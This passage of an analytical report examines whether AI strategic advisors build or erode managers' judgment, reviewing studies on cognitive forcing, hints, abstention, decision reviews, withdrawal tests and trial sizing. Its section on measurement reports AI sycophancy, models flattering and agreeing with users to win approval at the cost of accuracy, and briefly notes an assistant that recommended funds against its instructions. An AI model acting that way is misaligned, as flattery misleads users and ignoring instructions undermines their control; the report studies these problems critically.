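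Incentives also work against better oversight. Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi (2025), in *Rethinking the Governance of External Consultancy in the Public Sector*, count pressure to sell more work and the secrecy of commercial contracts among the obstacles. PolicyBristol suggests that consulting firms give less weight to sales and repeat business when they promote staff, and recommends that clients monitor results more closely or limit how often they rehire consultants. Limits on rehiring are the easiest to enforce because a client can apply them without the consultant's help.

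### In-house consultants

A client can also employ its own consultants. Collington told Green that when a new Danish government took office in 2019, it decided to halve spending on outside consultants. It also set up a public-sector consultancy so that ministries would not suddenly be without help. Collington did not say how well this had worked.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that hospital trusts spent less on outside consultants when more of their managers did similar work, such as planning changes and designing procedures. These managers may provide the same help, or they may see outsiders as rivals and keep them away. Lower spending alone does not show that the trusts got better advice.

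In 2026, Sturdy and colleagues completed the first national study of internal consultancy teams across the NHS in England. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* reports that these teams already work on strategy, data analysis and service redesign, at single trusts, regionally and nationally. Many managers don't know the teams exist, so a trust may pay an outside firm for expertise available elsewhere in the health service. Some teams are now forming a network to make themselves easier to find.

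The university says that in-house teams offer better value than many outside firms and leave more skill within the NHS. This is plausible, but the university's summary gives no measured results. The Indian trial provides some indirect evidence. Over nine years, companies copied many of the new practices from the factories that received help to their other factories, but few spread between companies in the trial. People seem to pass on what they have learned more easily within an organization than between organizations.

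An in-house team does not remove dependence altogether. If the grocery chain had two analysts who handled every large decision, its other managers might still learn nothing. But the chain would have gatekeepers, in Cohen and Levinthal's sense, who understood its delivery costs, could question an outside advisor and would not double their price when the contract came up for renewal.

### What changes with an AI advisor

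Consultants' high fees limit how much clients rely on them. The local consultants in Nigeria cost about $45 an hour, and the international ones in India about $320. At the OpenAI prices quoted earlier, a question with 10,000 tokens of company documents and a 2,000-token answer costs 2 cents. The grocery chain's managers could ask 40 such questions every working day for about $200 a year, less than the cost of one hour of the international consultants' time. Purpose-built tools and AI agents that work for hours cost more, but usually still far less than a team of people.

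Low prices strengthen the case for direct answers. If paying a specialist $2,000 for marketing help was worthwhile for a Nigerian company, good marketing help for $200 would be a much better deal. Small organizations that could never afford a consultant could also get advice.

But low prices also remove a useful check. When a hospital trust spends £1.2 million a year on consultants, someone is likely to ask whether it should hire 20 managers instead, while nobody at the grocery chain is likely to question a $200 bill. The NHS researchers detected demand inflation by tracking trusts' spending, but a client could come to rely heavily on a cheap AI advisor without any change in its accounts. To notice this, the chain would have to record which decisions its managers had handed over.

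The end of a consulting engagement is a second check on dependence. The Indian factories found out what they could do alone because the consultants left, and the practices they dropped showed which lessons had not lasted. An AI advisor can stay indefinitely, and its provider, unlike a consulting firm, does not have to win a new contract for each project. The chain might use the advisor for ten years and never learn whether its managers could plan without it.

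This also limits how far the encouraging results from consulting apply to AI. After the consultants left, clients in India and Mexico, and in most of the Belgian cases, used what they had gained. These results are reassuring about a few months of intensive help followed by independence, but they are much weaker evidence about an advisor that answers questions every day, which is closer to the accounting firm's seven years with its software.

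But an advisor that stays could prevent some of the losses seen in India. Several of the practices that factories most often dropped, such as monitoring defects and meeting to discuss them, needed managers' attention every day. An AI could check the defect records each morning and remind a new plant manager what the previous one did, so the factory would probably keep more of its good practices. But if the manager only followed the reminders, the understanding behind the practices would stay with the AI, and the factory could lose all of them at once if it lost the AI.

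## How an advisor can give answers and still build judgment

How much the factory's managers understand depends partly on how the AI reports defects each morning. It could list yesterday's defects and their causes, or it could ask the plant manager to suggest a cause before showing its own. The same model could do either with different instructions. An AI strategic advisor has the same choice, so it can give answers and still leave some of the thinking to the client.

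Researchers have tried several ways of keeping people thinking while an AI helps them. Most of their experiments measured how well people made decisions with the AI, and only a few measured what people could do later without it.

### Committing to a view first

One design makes clients write down their own answer before they see the advisor's. This is a kind of *cognitive forcing*, which means adding a step that stops people from automatically accepting an AI's suggestions.

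Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 people who looked at pictures of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button. These three kinds of delay had similar effects, so the researchers combined them:

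| Participants who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The delay more than tripled people's success rate when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall, the delay made almost no difference. Judging by the figures, people who had to wait did about five percentage points worse when the AI was right, although a gap that small could be chance.

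This matters more with a better advisor. If the same effects held for an advisor that is wrong 5% of the time, then in every 100 decisions the delay would prevent about one bad decision and cause about five. A client who commits to an answer before seeing the advice therefore also needs a good reason to override the advisor.

Participants found the delayed versions more complex. Those who liked and trusted the AI most also tended to perform worst when it was wrong, so a client's satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the design works.

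Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which none of three kinds of cognitive forcing reduced the AI's influence. De Jong's review of the field, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), reports that cognitive forcing mostly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. People also engage with it when they feel able to work out the answer, and otherwise tend to follow the AI. The grocery chain's managers might think carefully about deliveries per hour but enter any number that comes to mind for the cost of routing software.

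Some evidence suggests that committing first also helps people learn. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model. These students did no better at the time, but gained the most on a later task without AI.

In their own experiment, Kewenig and colleagues applied a similar idea to framing. They asked 297 office workers and other professionals to write two briefs with an AI. For the first brief, about half of them had extra controls that prompted them to set goals and divide up the task before the AI drafted anything. This group wrote better briefs both times, even though the controls were gone for the second. There was also some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. Yet they rated the AI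 as less helpful and more demanding.

Everyone still had the AI for the second brief, so the experiment shows that people learned to direct an AI but not that they could write a better brief alone. Directing an AI is still a useful skill for a client who expects to keep an advisor.

### Commenting on the client's reasoning

An advisor can also ask for the client's plan and comment on it instead of recommending one. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 21 people, most of them experienced investors, who managed a simulated portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. Each person used two assistants running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked investors to write down their planned trades and reasons, then added comments on problems such as overlapping funds.

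| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average number of countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Investors confident before seeing the results | 86% | 67% |
| Investors satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |
| Investors who would use a similar assistant | 86% | 76% |

With so few people, these figures are only suggestive. Investors were much more confident in RecommendAI's help beforehand than satisfied with it afterward, while their confidence in ExtendAI matched their later satisfaction. Writing down their reasons for ExtendAI may have helped them understand the risks. They may also have felt less responsible for trades that RecommendAI suggested, and blamed it when those trades did badly.

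ExtendAI took twice as long, mainly because of the writing. Some investors found its comments too general to act on. Others wanted reassurance, and one admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy." Investors who already had a detailed plan got little from the comments, while those still deciding found them more useful. The grocery chain's managers might therefore do better to show the advisor three rough sentences than a finished ten-page plan.

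Reicherts and colleagues told ExtendAI not to recommend particular funds because they wanted a clear contrast with RecommendAI. A real advisor could comment on the client's plan and then make a recommendation, as Forethought's draft instructions would allow. The investors were almost evenly split, with 11 preferring RecommendAI and 10 preferring ExtendAI, so not everyone wants the quickest answer.

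### Hints instead of solutions

The best evidence on hints comes from a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some students an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 for math practice. Others got a tutoring version, designed with input from teachers and instructed to give hints instead of answers. A third group had only their textbooks and notes.

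Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students with the ordinary version did 48% better than the third group in practice, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students with the tutoring version did 127% better in practice and about the same on the exam. Contractor and Reyes report exam differences of −0.19 standard deviations for the ordinary version and −0.01 for the tutoring version.

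Students were assigned a version, whereas the people who did worse in Liu and colleagues' trial had chosen to ask for answers, so this result is much better evidence that an advisor's design affects learning. But students who used the tutoring version learned no more than students with textbooks, so it only prevented a loss. The teachers' input may also have helped as much as the lack of answers.

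A tutor can give good hints about a math problem because it knows the solution. Nobody knows whether the grocery chain should build a delivery service, so an advisor that hinted at the answer would be pretending to know more than it does. Hints work better for the smaller skills that strategy depends on, such as calculating the cost of a delivery.

*From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026), an experiment on CPR training, tested withdrawing guidance gradually, which Bastani and colleagues did not do with their hints. Learners who had full visual and physical guidance throughout did slightly better immediately afterward, but those whose guidance faded during training did better on a later test. The experiment involved only about two dozen people and a physical skill. The chain could try something similar with lease comparisons. The advisor could do the first one, leave parts of the next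 few blank for the managers, and eventually only check the managers' work. This approach would not work for a decision that comes up once in ten years.

Commercial chatbots already offer a version of this design. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode as using guiding questions and supporting the user's own reasoning. These modes come from education. The nearest counterpart for businesses may be the coach in *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026), which helps adults learn at work. It asks a diagnostic question and gives limited help, then restricts what learners can request once they start an independent attempt. The published tests check whether the software sends the right instructions to the AI model, but not whether anyone learns more.

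A company may not need a special product, since the tutoring version in Turkey was GPT-4 with different instructions. The grocery chain could write similar instructions for its own advisor, but would have to check that the advisor followed them. In early tests, ExtendAI occasionally recommended specific funds despite instructions not to.

### Advisors that disagree

The chain could also ask one AI advisor to argue for building a delivery service and another to argue for renewing with the platform. The managers would then have to decide which argument fit their business.

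There is little evidence on using several AI advisors that disagree, and nobody seems to have tested whether they make clients better at deciding. Reicherts and colleagues describe a study by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate, arguing against an AI's recommendation or a group's majority view. In another study, Ma and colleagues compared an AI that made recommendations, one that gave evidence on both sides and one that challenged the user's choice. Each had advantages and drawbacks, but the study used a simple task, sorting texts into categories.

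Disagreement between advisors could still show a client where to look for mistakes. Suppose two advisors each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 18% of questions and both be wrong on only 1%. A client who checks every disagreement will check nine out of every ten questions the first advisor got wrong. If the second advisor shares half of those mistakes, the client will check only five. Different companies' models tend to give similar advice, which seriously limits this method.

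The chain could also average the same advisors' opinions. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which single AI evaluations of strategies were erratic and biased, but combining many gave reliable results. The average could give the chain's managers a better answer but hide the disagreement that would have made them think. An advisor could show them both the average and the strongest argument against it.

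This design gives the client more to read, and the client may choose an argument because it is better written. In the BCG experiment, graders gave high marks to wrong recommendations, which suggests that an AI told to defend one side can sound convincing even when that side is wrong.

### Leaving some questions unanswered

An advisor that sometimes declines to give advice leaves the client to decide alone. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people react to this. They asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. One group always got advice. The other group learned that the AI would give advice only when this was likely to help, and on two decisions the AI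 showed "No advice available." Both groups got sound advice on the last two decisions.

The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest switched to the AI's recommendation 53% of the time if it had sometimes declined to advise, and 38% of the time if it had always advised. For the others, the rates were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Constant advice seemed to wear out the self-rated experts. They accepted less of it as the session went on, even when their own answers were wrong. An AI that sometimes declined to give advice prevented this, and they also found it about 20% less mentally demanding. The pattern depended on how expert people thought they were, not on how accurate they actually were.

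Many executives also consider themselves experts, so an advisor that skips minor questions might have more influence on important ones. But accepting good advice is different from having good judgment, and the experiment did not measure whether people improved by deciding alone.

The drawback is that clients sometimes go without good advice. Wolczynski and colleagues withheld it at random to isolate people's reactions, but a real advisor should decline when it is unsure and explain why. If it tells the chain's managers "Your files don't show whether delivery keeps shoppers" instead of "no advice available," they know what to find out.

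### Reviewing decisions afterward

A review doesn't interfere with the client's decision, because the advisor comments only afterward. Chess players have trained this way for years. After a game on the website Lichess, they can use a program far stronger than any human to evaluate every move.

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed about 52,000 players over more than five years. Players who used reviews of their games appeared to improve, but the researchers found no average benefit once they accounted for motivation. Players were more likely to ask for a review after a win (21%) than after a loss (11%). Stronger players were more willing to study their losses, and access to reviews widened the gap between strong and weak players.

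To separate motivation from learning, Riedl and Bogert relied partly on when players first used the feature, but a player who has just discovered it may also be getting more serious about chess in other ways. Their result is a good reason to doubt that offering reviews is enough, though it does not show that reviews cannot work.

Reviews from the same program also made players' strategies more alike, which would be a problem for rival grocery chains with the same advisor. Camuffo and colleagues summarize a study by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), who found that AI can stand in for scarce human training partners. Learners who train this way may see fewer of the odd mistakes that people make. Managers who practice against a simulated platform that always acts sensibly may be unprepared for a real one that acts rashly.

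The grocery chain can't learn within seconds whether a decision was good, as a chess player can, so its reviews should focus on predictions that can be clearly checked within months. The chain should also choose in advance which decisions to review and when, because managers may otherwise review mostly their successes.

### Tools built for strategy

Camuffo and colleagues built Aristotle, an advisor specifically for strategic decisions, from ten AI assistants. Two help the user define the problem. Others turn the user's ideas into an explicit theory of what causes what, estimate its chances, and suggest tests. A coordinating program decides which assistant responds.

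In a December 2024 experiment, 976 managers each wrote a plan for a startup that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They then revised it alone, with GPT-4o, or with a version of Aristotle that had three assistants and also ran on GPT-4o. Experts rated the plans on a five-point scale without knowing who had used which tool.

Managers who used plain GPT-4o improved their plans by 0.26 points more than those who worked alone. Aristotle made no clear difference to plan quality on average, but its users raised their estimated chance of success by 3.3 percentage points more than those who worked alone. An advisor can therefore lead clients through a careful process and make them more confident without improving their plans.

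Aristotle did help experienced managers. Among the 184 with at least ten years of management experience, those who used Aristotle improved their plans by 0.42 points more than those who worked alone. Camuffo and colleagues describe this as improvement without inflated confidence, although these managers' confidence also rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Among the 113 participants with PhDs, Aristotle raised estimated chances of success by 8.4 percentage points without a clear gain in quality. Both groups were small and split among three versions, so the differences may not hold up.

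The test was deliberately hard for Aristotle to pass. The problem was fairly simple, and the version tested left out the assistants that help define problems and test ideas, which come closest to framing and later review. The test also did not measure whether managers could plan better without AI afterward.

### A sample exchange

The grocery chain's advisor could ask the managers to commit briefly to their own view, then give a direct answer and hold a review on a fixed date. Suppose the managers ask whether to build their own delivery service. The advisor replies, "I'll recommend something in a moment. First, how many deliveries an hour do you expect a van to make in your densest town, and what should delivery achieve?" The managers write that they expect four an hour and want to stop losing shoppers.

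This takes about ten minutes. The first answer gives the managers a prediction they can check later, and the second is part of framing. Promising a recommendation gives them less reason to look for a faster tool.

The advisor then answers: "Don't build yet. Renew with the platform for two years, without an exclusive contract. Vans at similar chains average 2.4 deliveries an hour in towns like yours. At that rate, a delivery would cost you $15 with your own van, compared with $12 through the platform. I can't tell whether delivery would keep shoppers. Try two vans at one store for three months. If each averages more than three deliveries an hour, I'd reconsider."

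A busy executive could act on this answer immediately, but it also shows the managers that they and the advisor disagree about one number, which is easier to investigate than a whole report. If they know that many of their customers live in two large retirement communities, they can explain why their town may be different. The advisor also admits what it doesn't know and says what would change its mind.

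Three months later, the vans have averaged 2.9 deliveries an hour. The advisor opens the review with, "You expected 4 and I expected 2.4. Before I give my explanation, what do you think happened?" The managers discover that vans often sat outside the store while staff packed orders. At that rate, each delivery costs about $12.41, so the platform is still slightly cheaper, but faster packing could change that.

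The managers explain the result first for the same reason they predicted it first. They also learn something about their own stores that they can use again. One trial can't show whether they or the advisor forecast better, but a record of 20 predictions would be more informative.

If six managers spend ten minutes on the commitment and an hour on the review, their time costs $350 at $50 an hour. Suppose this improves their chance of being right by 5 percentage points, a third as much as the full afternoon in the break-even rule. If they need their own judgment in 5% of decisions, the threshold is $140,000, compared with $160,000 for the afternoon. The return is about the same, but busy managers are more likely to find the time. (This leaves out the cost of the van trial, which the chain might want to run anyway.)

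### When clients only want the answer

The main difficulty is that users often prefer a quick answer and can get it from another tool. De Jong notes that organizations face pressure to choose faster products that offer the same help without extra steps. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that people get around an AI's restrictions when an unrestricted AI is available, and that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent.

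Even clients who stay with the advisor may stop thinking about its questions. People learn to dismiss repeated warnings, and de Jong suspects they will do the same with repeated prompts to reflect. Managers who reflect only when the software prompts them may also come to depend on the prompts.

An advisor can leave the quick answer available and make clients more aware of what they give up by taking it. Maier and colleagues tested this with 704 people, most of whom practiced fractions with an AI that gave full solutions on request. Between problems, some saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The feedback cut the odds of asking for a full solution by about half, so someone with a 50% chance of asking would now have a 32% chance. It also raised the odds of solving a problem on a later test without AI by about half, so someone with a 60% chance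 of solving it would now have a 69% chance.

Maier and colleagues also tried giving people ten points for a correct answer they had worked out with little or no help, but only one if they had asked for the full solution. This had no detectable effect, so showing people how they were using the AI looks more promising than rewarding effort with points.

This was another short experiment with fractions, and a manager who doesn't want to learn could ignore the feedback. But the feedback would be easy to adapt. Every three months, the grocery chain's advisor could report, "You asked me for 18 of your last 20 sales forecasts and made two yourselves." The managers might be happy with that, or they might decide to make the next five themselves.

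The chain's board can also refuse to consider a delivery proposal unless it includes the manager's own dated estimate, instead of having the advisor enforce that requirement. Managers would then gain little by switching to another chatbot. They could copy an estimate from it, but they would still have to explain it to the board at the review.

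## How to test whether an advisor builds or replaces judgment

A manager who defends an estimate well in front of the board may understand delivery costs, or may have asked the advisor that morning how to defend it. The board can't tell which from the meeting, and would need something like a withdrawal test to find out.

### Why satisfaction and good answers settle little

Client satisfaction and the quality of an advisor's answers are much easier to measure than the client's own judgment, but both can improve while that judgment declines. Suppose the grocery chain's planners used to make sales forecasts for new stores that were off by 15% on average. With the advisor, their forecasts are off by 8%, and they are delighted. If their forecasts without it would now be off by 20%, neither the advised forecasts nor a satisfaction survey would show it.

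Satisfaction is also a poor guide to the quality of advice, because people like sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were no more likely than those who chose another AI to say their choice gave the most useful advice, but they felt it understood them best. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more, even though it harmed their judgment.

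Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same OpenAI model different instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the model was right 82% of the time if told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and 60% of the time with no special instructions. Yet people who used the more accurate version found it less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. So a provider that chose by user ratings would choose the less accurate version.

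### Assisted gain and residual effect

Two comparisons help answer the question. The *assisted gain* is the performance of people using the advisor minus that of people without it. The *residual effect*, which a withdrawal test measures, is the performance of people who have lost the advisor minus that of people who never had it.

Forecasts are convenient for this because anyone can score them exactly. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A manager who gives a 70% chance that the platform will raise its fee scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it does and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

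Suppose a test produces these average scores:

| Managers | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Never had the advisor | 0.22 |
| Using the advisor | 0.15 |
| Same managers after losing the advisor | 0.25 |

The assisted gain is 0.22 − 0.15, or 0.07. After the advisor is withdrawn, the managers show a residual loss of 0.03 compared with those who never had it, and they forecast no better than someone who always answers "50%."

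Only 0.03 of the 0.10 difference between 0.15 and 0.25 is evidence that the managers' own skill has changed. The other 0.07 comes from losing the advisor's help, and anyone does worse without a useful tool.

Even a real loss may be worth accepting. If the managers used the advisor for 95% of their forecasts and worked alone on the rest, they would average 0.155, much better than 0.22. The advisor would make their average worse only if they worked alone more than 70% of the time. The loss matters more if the forecasts they make alone are the important ones, or if they need the same skill to catch the advisor's mistakes.

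The chain could not detect a loss this small from a few forecasts. A manager who correctly gives every event a 70% chance will average a Brier score of 0.21 in the long run. Over 20 forecasts, luck would typically move that average by about 0.04 in either direction.

### Planted errors, unfamiliar problems and framing

Forecasts test only part of judgment. An organizer can also test whether managers still check advice by planting errors in some of the advisor's recommendations, such as leaving fuel out of a cost estimate. Suppose 5 of 20 recommendations contain errors. A manager who rejects four of the bad ones and one of the good ones is checking well. A manager who rejects all 20 catches every error without using any judgment, so the organizer has to count wrongly rejected advice too. The recommendations should concern past or fictional decisions, so that nobody acts on a planted error.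 Because managers who expect a test will look harder than usual, mixing a few altered cases into several months of practice, with the managers' general consent, would reveal more about complacency than a single announced exam.

An unfamiliar problem shows whether managers have learned a way of thinking or only an answer. The organizer could ask them whether the chain should bake its own bread or buy it from a supplier. That question takes the same reasoning about fixed costs and volume as the delivery decision, but managers can't answer it by applying the three-deliveries rule.

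Framing is harder to test because there is no single right answer. One test gives managers two pages of facts about a fictional business and a question from its chief executive that overlooks the main problem. The chief executive asks which delivery app to join, but the figures show that younger shoppers are leaving because of high prices. The managers write down how they would frame the decision, and judges rate the answers without knowing who had an advisor.

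The test would need several judges. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) asked 468 online workers to rate AI models' replies. The typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Experienced strategists might agree more often. They might also be swayed by good writing, as the graders in the BCG experiment seem to have been, so they should decide which points a good answer must contain before reading any answers.

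### Abilities that change separately

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a general framework for such tests. In this framework, a "residual human state" is what a person carries away from a period of using AI. The AI's effect is the difference between that state and the one the person would have reached by another route, which may also involve AI. The grocery chain, for example, could compare managers who got direct answers from a model with managers who got judgment-building advice from the same model.

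The framework divides the state into parts, including skill, reliance on AI, bias and people's knowledge of how well they are doing. The research that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues review suggests that these parts can change independently. In a study by Vicente and colleagues, 86 medical students practiced diagnosing simulated cases. Some practiced with an AI that was right about most cases but always wrong about one type. When they later worked alone, those students got 26% of that type wrong, compared with 1% for the students who had practiced without AI. On other cases, they did as well as the students who had practiced without AI, or very slightly better.

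An average score would have hidden the differences between these results. If the chain's advisor consistently overestimates rural demand, the chain's planners might learn a lot about delivery costs but also pick up that mistake. A withdrawal test should therefore include the kinds of question the advisor is known to get wrong. The people taking it should also estimate how many answers they got right. In another study that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite, AI help improved people's logical reasoning, but they remained poor judges of their own performance.

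The framework is a way of organizing evidence, and none of the studies behind it was about strategy. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also note that the medical students may have learned a single faulty rule that happened to help with some cases and hurt with others.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalyzed the Turkish math trial, the best evidence so far that hints protect learning. The trial assigned whole classrooms to each version of GPT-4. Students in the same classroom share a teacher and tend to get similar results, so 44 classrooms provide much less information than 2,848 independent student sessions would. The reanalysis used statistical methods suited to so few classrooms, which left the estimates unchanged but much less certain. The large gains during practice held up, but the lower exam scores of students with the ordinary chatbot could easily be due to chance, and so could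 the gap between their scores and those of students with the tutoring version.

A trial should also keep testing the comparison group. In a study by Corbett and Tangen, 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology talked to an AI that corrected them, talked to an AI about something neutral, or read a text. Right afterward, belief in the misconception was 37 points lower (out of 100) among those the AI had corrected than among those who had the neutral conversation. Two months later the gap had narrowed to 21 points, mostly because the comparison group's belief had weakened without any correction. That accounted for 10 of the 16 points, and the corrected group's return toward its old beliefs accounted for the other 6.

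### What tests of AI models capture

Testing people is slow, so researchers more often test the models. HumanAgencyBench tests six behaviors, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. For each behavior, an AI wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another AI graded the replies of 25 models. In the test for encouraging learning, each reply starts with ten points and loses seven if it gives the final answer.

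The models averaged 33.5% on encouraging learning. The typical reply explained each step and then stated the answer, even though the imaginary user had asked for guidance without it. A company can learn something useful from this, because an advisor that can't hold back an answer on request can't teach with hints. (These were models from 2025 and earlier, so a buyer would need to test current ones.)

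The score still describes only the model's reply. The grading assumes that people learn more when a model withholds the answer, which would need to be tested in a trial. In Shen and Tamkin's small experiment, the two programmers with the best quiz average had the AI write the code and then asked it questions. The sample exchange about delivery would probably lose points because it ends in a recommendation, even though the managers made their own prediction first. A model could also score well by asking perfect guiding questions, even if the manager closes the window and tries another chatbot. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage using the score as a target and suggest randomized trials to measure effects on people.

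In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI, to protect privacy, to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that didn't fit the person's own values. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for any of these effects was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and appeared in fewer than 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the ones with this potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

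This is good evidence about what happens in conversations, but it was not designed to detect a loss of skill. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to people, not by what they can still do, so they don't consider a navigator disempowered if he forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS. They could also examine only one conversation at a time. If a planner asks for a sales forecast every Monday and gets a sound one, each conversation will look harmless, even if the planner can no longer make one after three years.

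Experiments confirm that a model's replies don't reliably predict its effect on people. The model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) was measurably sycophantic, but on average people still made more accurate and less extreme decisions after using it. A more sycophantic version moderated their decisions less. In Naveed and Fain's study, people who used the more accurate version to improve their emails ended up with emails that were not detectably better than anyone else's, even though its greater accuracy should have helped them more.

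### Testing a whole organization

An organization's foresight needs to be tested separately from its people's skills, because it can last even if some of them lose their skills and can decline even if most of them don't.

The easiest test is to find out who can explain the strategy. The chain could ask ten managers to spend five minutes writing down, separately and without AI, why it doesn't run its own vans and what would change that. It could then compare their answers with the record of the decision. If only one of the ten can explain it, the chain depends on one person, as the Indian factories did.

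A second measure is how early the chain notices threats. Suppose the platform opens its own grocery warehouse in a nearby city in March, a store manager mentions it in May, and the chain tries a response at two stores in September. The chain noticed after two months and acted after six. It should record whether a person or the advisor raised the alarm, and it should count false alarms, because a team that flags everything will also flag real threats early. Serious threats are rare, so one company might need years to see a trend. Researchers could learn faster by combining the records of many companies.

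The most revealing test is probably a planning round without AI. The chain could spend two days a year planning for one region with its AI tools switched off and see where the work stalls. It might stall, for example, because nobody knows which assumptions produced last year's sales targets.

However, splitting the managers into a team with AI and a team without would measure only how much the AI helps, not whether they have lost skill, because both teams have used the advisor all year. To measure its effect on unaided skill, the chain needs to compare people who have used the advisor for different tasks. For six months, half of its planners could make sales forecasts by hand and use the advisor to compare leases, while the other half did the reverse. Then everyone would do both tasks without the advisor. With a dozen planners, the test would detect only a large difference, but it would cost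 little.

### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have randomly assigned organizations to different kinds of AI advice and then tested their managers without the AI. Such a trial would need three groups: one that gets direct answers, one that gets judgment-building advice, and one that does its strategic work without AI. Both advisors should run on the same model and have access to the same kinds of company data, so that only their instructions differ. The judgment-building advisor could work like the one in the sample exchange about delivery.

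All the managers would take the forecasting, planted-error, unfamiliar-problem and framing tests before the trial. After a year the researchers would withdraw the advisors and test everyone again, immediately and three months later. They would have to assign whole firms to groups, because managers in the same firm share advice and attend the same meetings.

The main difficulty is size. A reasonable aim is to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average manager from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% power, and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, the number of people needed in each is

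2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With d at 0.2, that is about 393 people. But managers in the same firm resemble each other, as students in a classroom do. If the trial tests five managers per firm and their scores have a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8, times as many people. That makes about 707 managers in each group, from 142 firms:

| Aim of the trial | Managers per group | Firms per group | Firms in all three groups |
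|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 0.2 standard deviations | 707 | 142 | 426 |
| Detect 0.2 with a 0.5% risk of a false alarm | 1,198 | 240 | 720 |
| Detect 0.1 standard deviations | 2,826 | 566 | 1,698 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the stricter standard of proof for new claims about how AI affects people. The last row matters because the two kinds of advice may differ less from each other than either does from no advice.

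Testing ten managers per firm instead of five would only reduce the number of firms needed from 142 to about 110. Adjusting for scores on the tests given before the trial would help more. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, among firms as well as among managers, the adjustment would roughly halve the number of firms needed.

Failing to detect a loss would not show that direct answers are harmless. To show that, their defenders would have to state in advance the largest loss they consider acceptable, then show that the true loss is probably smaller. If they set the limit at 0.2 standard deviations, the study would need about as many firms as one designed to detect a loss of that size.

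Few trials of AI are close to this large. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run studies of how AI affects human performance. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial that splits 110 people into two equal groups can reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or more.

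*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from early test runs that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behavior rather than seek enough statistical power to formally test whether it helped. This is sensible advice for a pilot with ten or twenty firms, which could show whether managers answer the advisor's questions seriously or type any number to get past them. But a company choosing an advisor needs to know whether one kind of advice leaves managers more capable than another, and a description can't establish that.

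### Cost and the group without AI

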